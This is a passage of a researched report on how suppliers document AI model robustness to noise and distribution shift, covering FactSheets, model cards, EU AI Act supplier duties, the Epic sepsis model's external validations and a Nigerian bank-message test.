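| "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?" | "Extremely poor" with other types of sensor, and worse for people who often have cuts on their hands |
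| "Are there any performance guarantees/bounds?" | Not answered |
| "Does the service allow for checking for differences between training and usage data?" | No |
| "What are the domains and applications the service was tested on or used for?" | Tested only on call-centre employees |
| "List applications or scenarios for which the service is not suitable." | Investigating or prosecuting crimes, or anything else except access control |

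These answers would help the lock maker, who would learn not to change the sensor. The maker could also see that banks already use the service, although the supplier has tested it only on call-centre staff. But the supplier gives no figure for cut fingers or other sensors. The only error rates come from a public collection of fingerprints, where the equal error rate was 3.7%, measured at the setting where the checker wrongly rejects people as often as it wrongly accepts them.

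Arnold and colleagues kept the fictional supplier's answers short and expected real suppliers to give more detail. But the form accepts "Proprietary" as an answer, and the fictional supplier uses it when asked how it monitors the service for drift. The paper says a FactSheet will tell buyers how a service may respond to "untested scenarios", but the form has no separate question about them. The form also doesn't mention noise, so the supplier of Befehl could answer every question without reporting any results from a noisy room.

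The proposal addresses the risk that suppliers will choose flattering tests. Arnold and colleagues want standard measures and test conditions, and argue that sufficiently precise definitions could make compulsory outside testing unnecessary. They would also let suppliers add results to a FactSheet but not remove any. If Befehl did badly on Austrian German, its supplier could add a better result later, but the bad one would remain. A supplier could still test in private and enter only the results it liked. Arnold and colleagues expect software to fill in most of the FactSheet while the supplier builds the service, which would make this harder.

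### What model cards added

Shortly after the first FactSheets paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for individual models. Its main contribution was to make separate results for groups, and for combinations of groups, central to the document. The paper cites a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

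The groups can also be defined by equipment or surroundings. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists both among the factors that a model card should cover. A card for Befehl could therefore give separate results for Austrian speakers, for ward noise, and for Austrian speakers in ward noise.

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the original prompts, which have separate entries for "relevant factors" and "evaluation factors". Relevant factors are conditions that could affect performance, and evaluation factors are those for which the supplier reports results. The buyer should ask about any condition that appears only under relevant factors. These two entries come closer than the FactSheet questions to a declaration of what the supplier has not tested, although the supplier still decides what counts as relevant.

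Reporting results separately for each combination of conditions requires a lot of data. Three accents, four noise levels and two microphones make 24 combinations, so 2,400 clips would leave 100 for each. If Befehl got 90% of the clips in one combination right, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 6 percentage points either way, even with a different speaker in every clip. Many of the differences between the 24 figures could be due to chance.

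### A robustness card for seizure detectors

Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, designed a model card specifically for robustness. It accompanies their software for testing programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The software alters recordings, runs a detector on them and compares the detector's output with expert labels.

The alterations fall into three categories. "Environment" covers equipment problems such as lost electrodes, poor contact, different filters and lower sampling rates. "Noise" covers electronic hiss, mains hum, movement spikes and badly chosen filters for removing the hum. The third category is deliberate attacks, which test a different kind of robustness. Most alterations come in several strengths, so the tester can see where performance starts to fall.

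Mohammadi and Zarei demonstrated the software on one detector, SeizureTransformer, using one collection of recordings from Temple University Hospital. The detector found 195 of about 340 seizures in the unaltered recordings.

| Recording | Seizures found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57% | 16.7 |
| Hiss 20 decibels below the signal | 56% | 14.7 |
| Hiss 5 decibels below the signal | 44% | 6.2 |
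| Hiss as strong as the signal | 36% | 1.5 |
| Strong, frequent movement spikes | 49% | 8.3 |
| Either of two electrode pairs lost | 0% | 0 |

Heavy hiss made the detector miss more seizures but also raise far fewer false alarms. A supplier that reported only false alarms could claim that hiss improved the detector's performance.

Mohammadi and Zarei caution that losing electrodes may test whether a detector can accept the altered input at all, not how well it finds seizures. In the main test, the detector found no seizures when certain electrodes were lost. In a smaller test on ten patients, they ran the detector repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and losing the same electrodes hardly changed how often it signalled a seizure. These results are hard to reconcile. In the main test, four different filters and 15 versions of poor electrode contact also produced the same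 figures as unaltered recordings. The detector's own processing might have removed the changes, or some of them might never have reached it. In the smaller test, the filters did change its output.

The baseline also differs from the one SeizureTransformer's developers published. They reported that the model found 71% of seizures in the test set, compared with 57% when Mohammadi and Zarei ran the same trained model on the same test set in their own software. A difference of 14 percentage points would matter to a hospital, although Mohammadi and Zarei call the differences slight. This is another reason for a declaration to state exactly how the supplier ran the model.

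The card has fields for the developers, the code and trained weights, the recordings, the kinds of alteration and the results on unaltered data. For robustness, it gives one range per measure in each category. To fill in the range, a supplier finds the lowest and highest result for each kind of alteration, then averages the lows and the highs separately. Applying this rule to the share of seizures that SeizureTransformer found gives:

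| Category | Range on the card | Actual lowest and highest results |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 49–50% | 0–61% |
| Noise | 50–58% | 36–59% |

The narrow range of 49% to 50% comes from averaging the zeros for lost electrodes with much better results for everything else. No environment test had a result in that range. A hospital that read only the card would conclude that equipment problems had a small and predictable effect. Mohammadi and Zarei also require suppliers to submit a file with a separate row for every test, and the hospital should read that first.

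Mohammadi and Zarei argue that their alterations imitate the differences between hospitals well enough that the core assessment doesn't need tests on a second hospital's recordings. That claim seems too strong. Adding mains hum to the Temple recordings shows how a detector handles hum, but the patients and their types of epilepsy stay the same. The card also has no field for intended use, so a supplier could complete it without saying whether the detector is meant for children or adults.

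### Declarations that software can read

A company that uses dozens of models may want software to compare their declarations. Many companies already keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. SPDX (2024), an open standard for these lists, covers AI models and datasets. ISO/IEC has a draft international standard based on it.

SPDX can record robustness results, but only in a basic form. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* describes an optional text field for a model's limitations and another for information about its application. Each measurement consists of a name and a value. In an example from SPDX, the name is "f1" (a common accuracy score) and the value is 0.4669192, but the entry doesn't include the test conditions. The supplier of Befehl could invent a name such as "accuracy_austria_ward_noise", but another supplier would probably choose a different one.

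CycloneDX, a rival format from the software security foundation OWASP, is better suited to the task. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* has sections on technical limitations and performance trade-offs. The format lets a supplier give each performance figure a measure, a value, a confidence interval and a "slice", which names the part of the data the figure applies to. A supplier could report Befehl's accuracy for the slice "Austrian speakers in ward noise". But slice names are free text, so software can't tell whether one supplier's "ward noise" is as loud as another's.

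### Conformity to what?

The main objection is that a declaration of conformity needs something to conform to. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a standard can set the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test method, while the manufacturer chooses the material. A speech recogniser for hospital wards has no equivalent pass mark. In 2019, Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard even for how to test performance under distribution shift. ISO's draft now offers a method, but each organisation sets its own threshold. A supplier could follow the method, justify a maximum drop of 30 points for an undemanding use and truthfully declare that it had met the standard.

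A supplier can declare measured results without a pass mark. It can state that Befehl 2.1 got 95% of commands right under named conditions, give the number of speakers and the confidence interval, and sign the statement. The buyer then decides whether 95% is enough. The supplier is still accountable, because a retest could refute the claim. If the bed maker wants a declaration of conformity in the strict sense, it can write its own requirement into the purchase contract. Merkel notes that procurement documents can supply the requirements for a declaration.

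This is a good answer for a buyer considering one model, but it doesn't make different suppliers' results comparable. Arnold and colleagues hope FactSheets will become as routine as Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient appliances. But Energy Star relies on independent certification, as Carnahan and Phelps point out, whereas a FactSheet can rest entirely on the supplier's own tests. If one supplier reports 94% accuracy with a television in the background and another reports 91% with a monitor alarm, the bed maker still won't know which recogniser would work better on the wards, even if both figures are true.

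## What the law makes suppliers hand over, and the case for asking no more

A supplier making a voluntary declaration can leave out noise and unfamiliar speakers altogether. The EU AI Act will limit that freedom, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applications or a safety component of a medical device. The main duties for these systems fall on the provider, the company that places the finished system on the market under its own name. The provider is usually the buyer of the model. The supplier has the narrower duty of helping the buyer comply.

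None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which a law firm's marked-up copy, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The suppliers' duties start on the same dates, so for now a buyer gets what it can negotiate.

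Whether the maker of the voice-controlled hospital bed falls under these rules depends on what the voice control does. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Since July, software that serves only convenience or user assistance has not counted as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Voice control that only switches off the light is probably exempt, but if it raises the head section under a patient with a spinal injury, it may well be covered, provided that type of bed needs a third-party assessment.

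Even if it does, the bed maker can't be sure which duties it will have in 2028, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit some of them where another EU law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties to limit, and these could include the robustness requirement and the supplier's duty to help.

### What the bed maker must tell hospitals

The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A monitor alarm on a ward seems to fall under that wording. The Austrian accent of a patient from Graz is a less obvious case because it is neither an error nor a fault, but the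 general requirement of appropriate robustness probably applies to it. A separate paragraph of the article covers deliberate attacks.

The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" and no unit for robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, identifies shortcomings in these requirements and tries to connect them to the terms machine-learning researchers use. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) asks what has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand. For a voice-controlled bed, a provider could decide that the share of correct commands has to stay stable, or the share of dangerous movements, and the choice could change the verdict on the same recogniser.

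Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use, but has no matching requirement for robustness. A bed maker that read only this article might print "95% of commands correct" and leave out ward noise. Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, however, the instructions must give the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data.

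Read literally, "known and foreseeable" limits the duty to disclose what lowers robustness to circumstances that are both. A neighbouring point in the same article, on risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, says "known or foreseeable" instead. If nobody has tested Befehl 2.1, the bed's command recogniser, on Austrian speakers, a drop in accuracy is easy to foresee, but a provider could argue that it isn't known. A court might well reject this reading, but until one does, a company has some reason not to run a test whose result it would have to disclose.

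### What the supplier must tell the bed maker

The amended Act has two separate rules on what a company further up the chain owes to the provider. Both are in the European Commission's *Article 25* text:

| | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A company rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or gives another system a new, high-risk purpose | A provider uses another company's model, system, tool or component in its own high-risk system |
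| What the other company owes | Necessary information and reasonably expected access, including, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | The necessary information, capabilities, access and help that the two specify in a written agreement |
| How it can avoid the duty | By clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one | By offering the component to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose AI model |

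The July amendment added the list of documents, failure modes and testing access to Article 25(2). It also added "AI model" to Article 25(4), which had named only systems, tools, services, components and processes.

Befehl 2.1 is a model that the bed maker builds into its own product, so Article 25(4) applies, and it gives the bed maker no explicit right to a list of failure modes. The bed maker has to argue that the list is necessary for compliance and get it into the contract. If Befehl were a complete voice-control system for household lamps, and the bed maker gave it a new purpose in a hospital, the law would explicitly mention failure modes. It is hard to see why a buyer should have a weaker claim to this information when it buys only the model.

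Neither rule expressly requires the supplier to run a new test. A supplier that has no recordings of Austrians has no known limitation to report, and access for testing helps only a buyer that has recordings to test on. A written agreement could require the supplier to run the test, since the Act also mentions "other assistance", but the bed maker would have to persuade the supplier to sign it.

The open-source exception may remove even this. If the supplier had published Befehl under a free and open-source licence, it would probably owe the bed maker nothing. The exception excludes general-purpose models, but a model that recognises 20 commands is hardly general-purpose. The exception may not cover models at all, because the amended sentence on who has duties lists models separately from components, while the sentence on the exception still lists only tools, services, processes and components.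 But excluding general-purpose models would make little sense if the exception didn't cover other models.

The July amendment stops most of the Act from applying directly to machines, and the Commission has to write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Council of the EU text lists the parts the Commission must carry over, which include the requirements on accuracy, robustness and instructions for use, but not Article 25. Unless the Commission adds a similar provision, a company that puts Befehl into an industrial press will have to show that its voice control is robust, but won't have the bed maker's right to a written agreement.

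### Documentation for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had a separate duty to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its data. The annex doesn't require any performance results, including results on noisy or out-of-distribution inputs.

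The Model Documentation Form in the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models has the same gap. It adds entries on topics such as the training process, computing power and energy use, many of them meant for regulators. A supplier could complete every entry without reporting how often the model fails on scanned receipts or messages full of typos. The general duty to explain limitations might still require the supplier to mention a serious weakness it knew about, but the form has no entry for a measured drop in performance and gives suppliers no reason to measure one.

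### Spain's guide and its false-complaint example

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a robustness guide that tries to explain what providers should do in practice (AESIA, 2025). It came out of a pilot scheme in which companies tested the Act's requirements. The guide isn't binding, and the agency plans to revise it in light of the July amendment.

One of its two running examples is a system that helps police identify false complaints. The worst error is to label a true complaint as false, because officers may then fail to deal with a real crime. AESIA wants the provider to check that small changes in wording don't tip the system's verdict:

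1. Choose equal numbers of true and false complaints from the verification data.
2. Prepare a broad collection of ordinary Spanish words.
3. Make new versions of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Compare the system's response to the new versions with its response to the originals.

This test takes little computing power and needs no new complaints, but it can change a complaint's meaning. In a 200-word complaint, the program would change ten words at random. If one of them were "knife" or "yesterday", the new text would describe different events, and a changed verdict might be reasonable. Like the random typos that Zhao and colleagues tested, random word changes also bear little resemblance to people's real mistakes. AESIA's example sets no limit on how many verdicts may change, so two providers could get the same result and reach opposite conclusions.

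The test also doesn't cover kinds of complaint that the system has never seen. AESIA treats that as drift, which it expects, and has officers record the correct answer whenever the system is wrong so that the provider can use these cases in a later update. That may improve the next version, but the police still won't know how the present one would handle a new type of fraud.

The guide is more useful on documentation. AESIA wants providers to state the minimum acceptable value for each robustness measure and the range of input data over which it holds, and to update both after retraining or a change in operating conditions. Providers should also supply a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down if it can't meet those minimums. For the bed, that could be a light that signals the patient to use the handset when the ward is too loud.

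Some of AESIA's other advice would be hard to follow. It wants providers of high-risk systems to verify global as well as local robustness, but global proofs are rarely feasible for speech. It also asks developers of speech recognisers to demonstrate that their training data was diverse enough to cover accents, background noise and technical vocabulary, but this is no substitute for reporting an error rate on each. And AESIA addresses the provider throughout, as if the company that sells the finished system had also trained the model. A bed maker that bought Befehl can't demonstrate anything about the training data unless the supplier gives it that information.

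### The European standard that does not exist yet

A European standard could settle much of what the Act leaves open. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the parts of the law it covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting a series for this purpose, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft).

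The series has changed its numbering, and robustness has moved from Part 2 to Part 5. AESIA's guide, from December 2025, refers to Part 2, "Accuracy and Robustness", as the future basis for assessment. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue, ISS (2025). By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, on the European standards website StandICT.eu, lists Part 4 as accuracy alone. The German standards institute, DIN, began Part 5 as a separate project on 4 August 2026, according to its own *AI trustworthiness framework* page, which lists no draft.

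Searching by title can still mislead, because a second German entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" but has an abstract about transparency. If a supplier offers "conformity with prEN 18229-2", the buyer should ask for the date and full title, since the number alone could refer to either subject.

The committee has already published EN 18286:2026, a quality-management standard that began as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The Act requires providers to have procedures for testing before, during and after development, and the standard can help them organise that work. But it doesn't set the share of commands that a recogniser must get right, so a supplier could hold a valid certificate for its procedures and still sell a model that fails on a noisy ward.

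The bed maker may get less help than it hopes for, even from a finished Part 5. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the model, while the planned standards are meant to cover every sector. It proposes adding more specific layers beneath the general standard. ISO/IEC 24029 offers methods for measuring robustness, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

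### An American rule that asks about external validation

The US government's HTI-1 rule of 2024 sets a more specific duty for health software. Developers of certified health-record software who supply a predictive tool with it, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, must give users 31 items of information about the tool.

Several items concern external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or organisation that had no part in developing it. Developers must describe where the validation took place, who did it and how representative the patients were. Separate items cover the tool's performance on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere. A hospital can compare the two figures to judge, at least roughly, how well the tool will work in new places. If there has been no external validation, the developer may report that the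 information is unavailable, but it can't leave the item out. The EU Act has no equivalent requirement for suppliers.

The rule doesn't bind an independent company when the hospital itself adds the company's tool to its records system, and none of the rule's items specifically covers noisy inputs, such as mistyped laboratory values. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health software, so hospitals should check which version is in force before they rely on it.

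### The case for narrow duties

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) makes the fullest argument for keeping suppliers' duties narrow under the EU Act. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE says the views are the author's alone. Microsoft sells AI models to other companies and would benefit from lighter duties, so the argument should be examined closely but not dismissed for that reason.

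Schnurr starts from the risk that more disclosure could leave buyers worse off. If suppliers find their duties uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to sell to anyone who builds high-risk systems. Medicine is one of the high-risk fields where AI could do the most good, so patients would lose out if the best models were unavailable there. Long questionnaires from each customer would also burden suppliers with thousands of customers, and the broad and speculative requests would delay answers to the important ones.

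Schnurr would therefore limit requests to what the provider needs for a specific obligation under the Act. The bed maker could ask how Befehl performs in ward noise, because Article 15 requires robustness, but it could not demand every internal test report in case one proved useful. He would also let providers ask for more when a component has more influence on the finished system's risks. By that standard, the bed maker could ask for a good deal about its recogniser, because the bed moves on command.

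Schnurr treats performance information as potentially sensitive because disclosing it may affect competition. General facts, such as a model's purpose and main functions, could be public. Suppliers would share performance results and test procedures with individual buyers, under a non-disclosure agreement if necessary. The most sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted private body, which would check it without passing it on. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this last route, since the supplier owes its duty to the provider.

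Suppliers should also be free to rule out high-risk uses in their terms of use or contracts. Article 25(2) already allows this for finished systems, and Schnurr would read a similar freedom into Article 25(4), which doesn't mention one. But he would not let a supplier escape its duties by pointing to a standard clause if it markets its model for hospitals, or knows about and accepts such a use within an existing contract.

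Finally, information would pass along the chain of contracts. If the bed maker rents Befehl from a cloud company that licenses it from the developer, the bed maker would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer. Schnurr considers this more practical than separate agreements with everyone involved, because a provider may not know all its suppliers and a supplier may not know where its model ends up. An AI agent can even call an outside web service while it is running, with no chance to sign an agreement beforehand. He concedes that the Act largely does not specify what the cloud company could demand from the developer, so the result would depend on their contract.

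### What Schnurr would have suppliers share about robustness

Schnurr is less restrictive on Article 15 than his general argument might suggest. He accepts that a provider can in principle test the finished system without the supplier's help, but adds that information from the supplier can help the provider find the causes of poor performance and can reveal weaknesses that those tests might miss. He lists the kinds of information that suppliers may need to provide, as a first proposal for discussion.

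The list is sensible, and it covers both noise and distribution shift. Its weakness is that a supplier could answer it in words that the buyer can't check. The answers below are invented for Befehl 2.1:

| Schnurr's category | A vague answer | An answer the bed maker could use |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | "About 95% accurate" | 95% of 2,000 quiet clips correct, one clip per speaker, all from Germany |
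| Variation across inputs and contexts | "Somewhat lower for regional accents" | 80% of 200 Austrian clips correct, one clip per speaker |
| Triggers for worse performance | "Loud background noise" | From 95% to 90% on the same 500 clips, with ward noise 10 decibels below the speech |
| Test procedures and scope | "Extensive internal testing" | Live audio, version 2.1; no tests with two people talking at once |

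Both columns fit the categories. The AI Office, a Commission body, may draw up voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. If it adopts Schnurr's list, it should add the test conditions, the number of speakers and the version tested. These additions would take a supplier little extra work if it has already run the tests.

### The buyer remains responsible for what it cannot see

The bed maker has to ensure that the finished bed complies, whatever the supplier withholds. Article 16 of the Act puts this duty on the provider and makes no exception for weaknesses that came with a bought model. If patients in Vienna can't stop the bed by voice, the regulator will turn to the bed maker first. The bed maker can then claim against the supplier only if their contract allows it.

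This makes it risky to rely on requests alone, because a buyer can ask only about problems that it suspects. Suppose the supplier's internal tests show that Befehl gets only 60% of commands right when the speaker wears an oxygen mask. The bed maker may not think to ask about masks, and its own tests with healthy volunteers won't reveal the problem. Schnurr addresses this by recommending that agreements combine answers to buyers' requests with information that suppliers volunteer, especially when a model changes. For robustness, the volunteered information seems more important, and a buyer should insist on a clause that covers known failures as well as updates.

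Schnurr also concedes that differences in power and information may prevent the parties from settling everything by contract. A small bed maker is unlikely to get special terms from a large cloud company. He adds that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most. He proposes official guidance and, in some cases, mechanisms beyond the contract, but says little about what those mechanisms would be.

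Letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses could bring about the outcome he wants to avoid. Adding an exclusion to the terms of use is much cheaper than testing on Austrian speakers. If most suppliers of good recognisers added one, medical companies would have to choose from what was left. A stated exclusion is still better than an unstated one, because the bed maker then knows to look elsewhere before it has built anything.

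Passing information along a chain creates a different problem, because a developer's accurate results can mislead if a later company runs the model differently. A developer may test a speech recogniser on whole recordings, while the cloud company runs it on short chunks. In the NatWest tests, that change roughly doubled one model's errors for Scottish speakers. Each company in the chain should therefore have to report how it runs the model, as well as forwarding the developer's figures.

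Confidentiality is harder to justify for noise and distribution shift than for deliberate attacks. Schnurr discusses robustness and cybersecurity together and warns that malicious actors could exploit the information. That is a good reason to protect details of how to fool a model on purpose, but a weak one for hiding a 15-point drop for Austrian speakers, which any customer with enough recordings could measure. There may still be a commercial reason for secrecy, but it has a commercial drawback too, since buyers can't compare suppliers on figures they see only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement would also conflict with the bed maker's duty under Article 13 to tell hospitals about known circumstances that reduce the bed's robustness. The bed maker would have to measure the drop on the finished bed and publish its own figure, or negotiate permission to disclose the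 supplier's.

Schnurr sets a minimum that both sides could probably accept. The supplier must provide all information relevant to compliance that the provider "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means". It is usually clear that this includes facts about the training data, because only the supplier has them. It is unclear whether it includes how the model handles noise and unfamiliar speakers, since the bed maker has the model and could in principle record 200 Austrians itself. What the supplier owes then depends on how much testing a buyer can reasonably be expected to do.

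## The case for tests run by the buyer

Some argue that the buyer should do most of the testing, because robustness depends on conditions that only the buyer knows. The supplier of Befehl 2.1 cannot know that the bed maker will put the microphone inside the headboard, or that one command in fifty will come through an oxygen mask. Even if it tested a hundred kinds of noise, it could miss both. On this view, the supplier's main duty is to state the limits it knows about and give buyers access to the model for testing.

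A supplier can meet that duty fairly cheaply, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier's own figures. A test run by the buyer is a form of external validation. American hospitals have tested one commercial model this way for years, and their experience supports the case for such tests but also shows its main weakness.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC here is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one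 who doesn't.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

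The hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested. Fierce Healthcare reported that at that threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", but that figure is an AUROC, which is not a share of correct answers. Based on the published figures, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly. A buyer testing for something rare should therefore ignore overall accuracy and look at missed cases and false alarms separately.

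Epic and the University of Michigan researchers measured different things, so the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63 is not strictly a drop in performance. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Because the methods differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from Michigan's patients and how much from the stricter test. The stricter test is the relevant one for a hospital, since an alert is of little use once the doctor has ordered antibiotics. When researchers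 later used only data from before any treatment or medical test, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Better evidence of distribution shift comes from a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network. The Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Epic could hardly have given a single figure in its documents that would have been useful to all nine hospitals.

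### Epic's reply and its second model

In 2021 Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model, as a hospital needs to do before using it. Epic also said, as Jercich reported, that their threshold was low and would suit a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The low threshold explains some of the false alarms but not the AUROC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at the one they used. The objection about tuning is fairer, but it also supports the argument for local tests, because a hospital that has to tune the model also has to measure the result.

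Epic had already started work on a second version, which it released in 2022. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, because doctors from leading health organisations had helped it decide that this was the best one. Hospitals can also train the second version further on their own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

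Three groups published tests of the second version in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed its use at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores, before deciding whether to use it (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area without local training (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

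| Test | Local training | Hospital encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 31,951 | 0.86 per patient, 0.62 per prediction |

The second version outperformed the first at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, and its results were close to or above Epic's. This time, an outside test largely confirmed the supplier's figures.

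But those figures would not have told a hospital what score should trigger an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed to set it at 37. Epic's suggested starting score of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

Epic also warns that scores from the first hour are unreliable if the patient's blood count isn't back yet. The effect of that limit varied with how quickly each hospital ran its blood tests. At Emory, 10% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score, and in Michigan 30% did. Epic had stated the limit, as this view of its duties requires, but only the hospitals could measure its effect.

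The result also depends on what the tester counts. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, using only the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. This is the usual method, and it produced about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one. The second set of figures is probably closer to what a nurse experiences.

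Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results for the first version from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. They caution that the average won't predict performance at any one hospital, because the sites differed so much, and advise hospitals to run such models silently before relying on them. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its older models and that it also already advises customers to validate locally.

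It is less clear whether hospitals act on the results. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and been satisfied, and others may have lacked the records to train the second version. But a policy that relies on buyers' tests must account for buyers who don't run them or don't act on the results.

### A cheap test on Nigerian bank messages

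A local test can be small. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) tested whether language models could tell scams from genuine messages sent by Nigerian banks and payment companies. They wrote 150 messages, of which 66 were legitimate, 58 were scams and 26 were ambiguous. The legitimate ones followed the alert formats of real institutions such as GTBank and OPay. Six models classified every message under three conditions: with no instructions beyond the task, with a general safety instruction, and with an instruction that named Nigerian institutions and explained how to judge their messages.

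With no instruction, Mistral Small flagged 85% of the legitimate messages as suspicious or fraudulent, and GPT-4o mini flagged 82%. The general instruction reduced these rates to 45% and 39%. It helped Qwen 2.5 7B far more, cutting its rate from 59% to 5%. With the Nigerian instruction, Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 6% and Grok 3 Mini 9%, but GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 39% to 48%. That rise is six extra false alarms in 66 messages, so it may be chance, but a bank couldn't assume that local instructions would help.

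A bank that looked only at false alarms would have picked Llama, which raised two fewer than Grok. It would then have missed about 26% of the scams, compared with 3% for Grok.

All six models are older, so their error rates don't show how the models a bank could buy in late 2026 would perform. The researchers also had no comparison set, such as British bank messages, so they can't show that the Nigerian formats caused the errors. The models might wrongly flag bank alerts from any country. A Nigerian bank choosing between these models would care more about the error rate than its cause.

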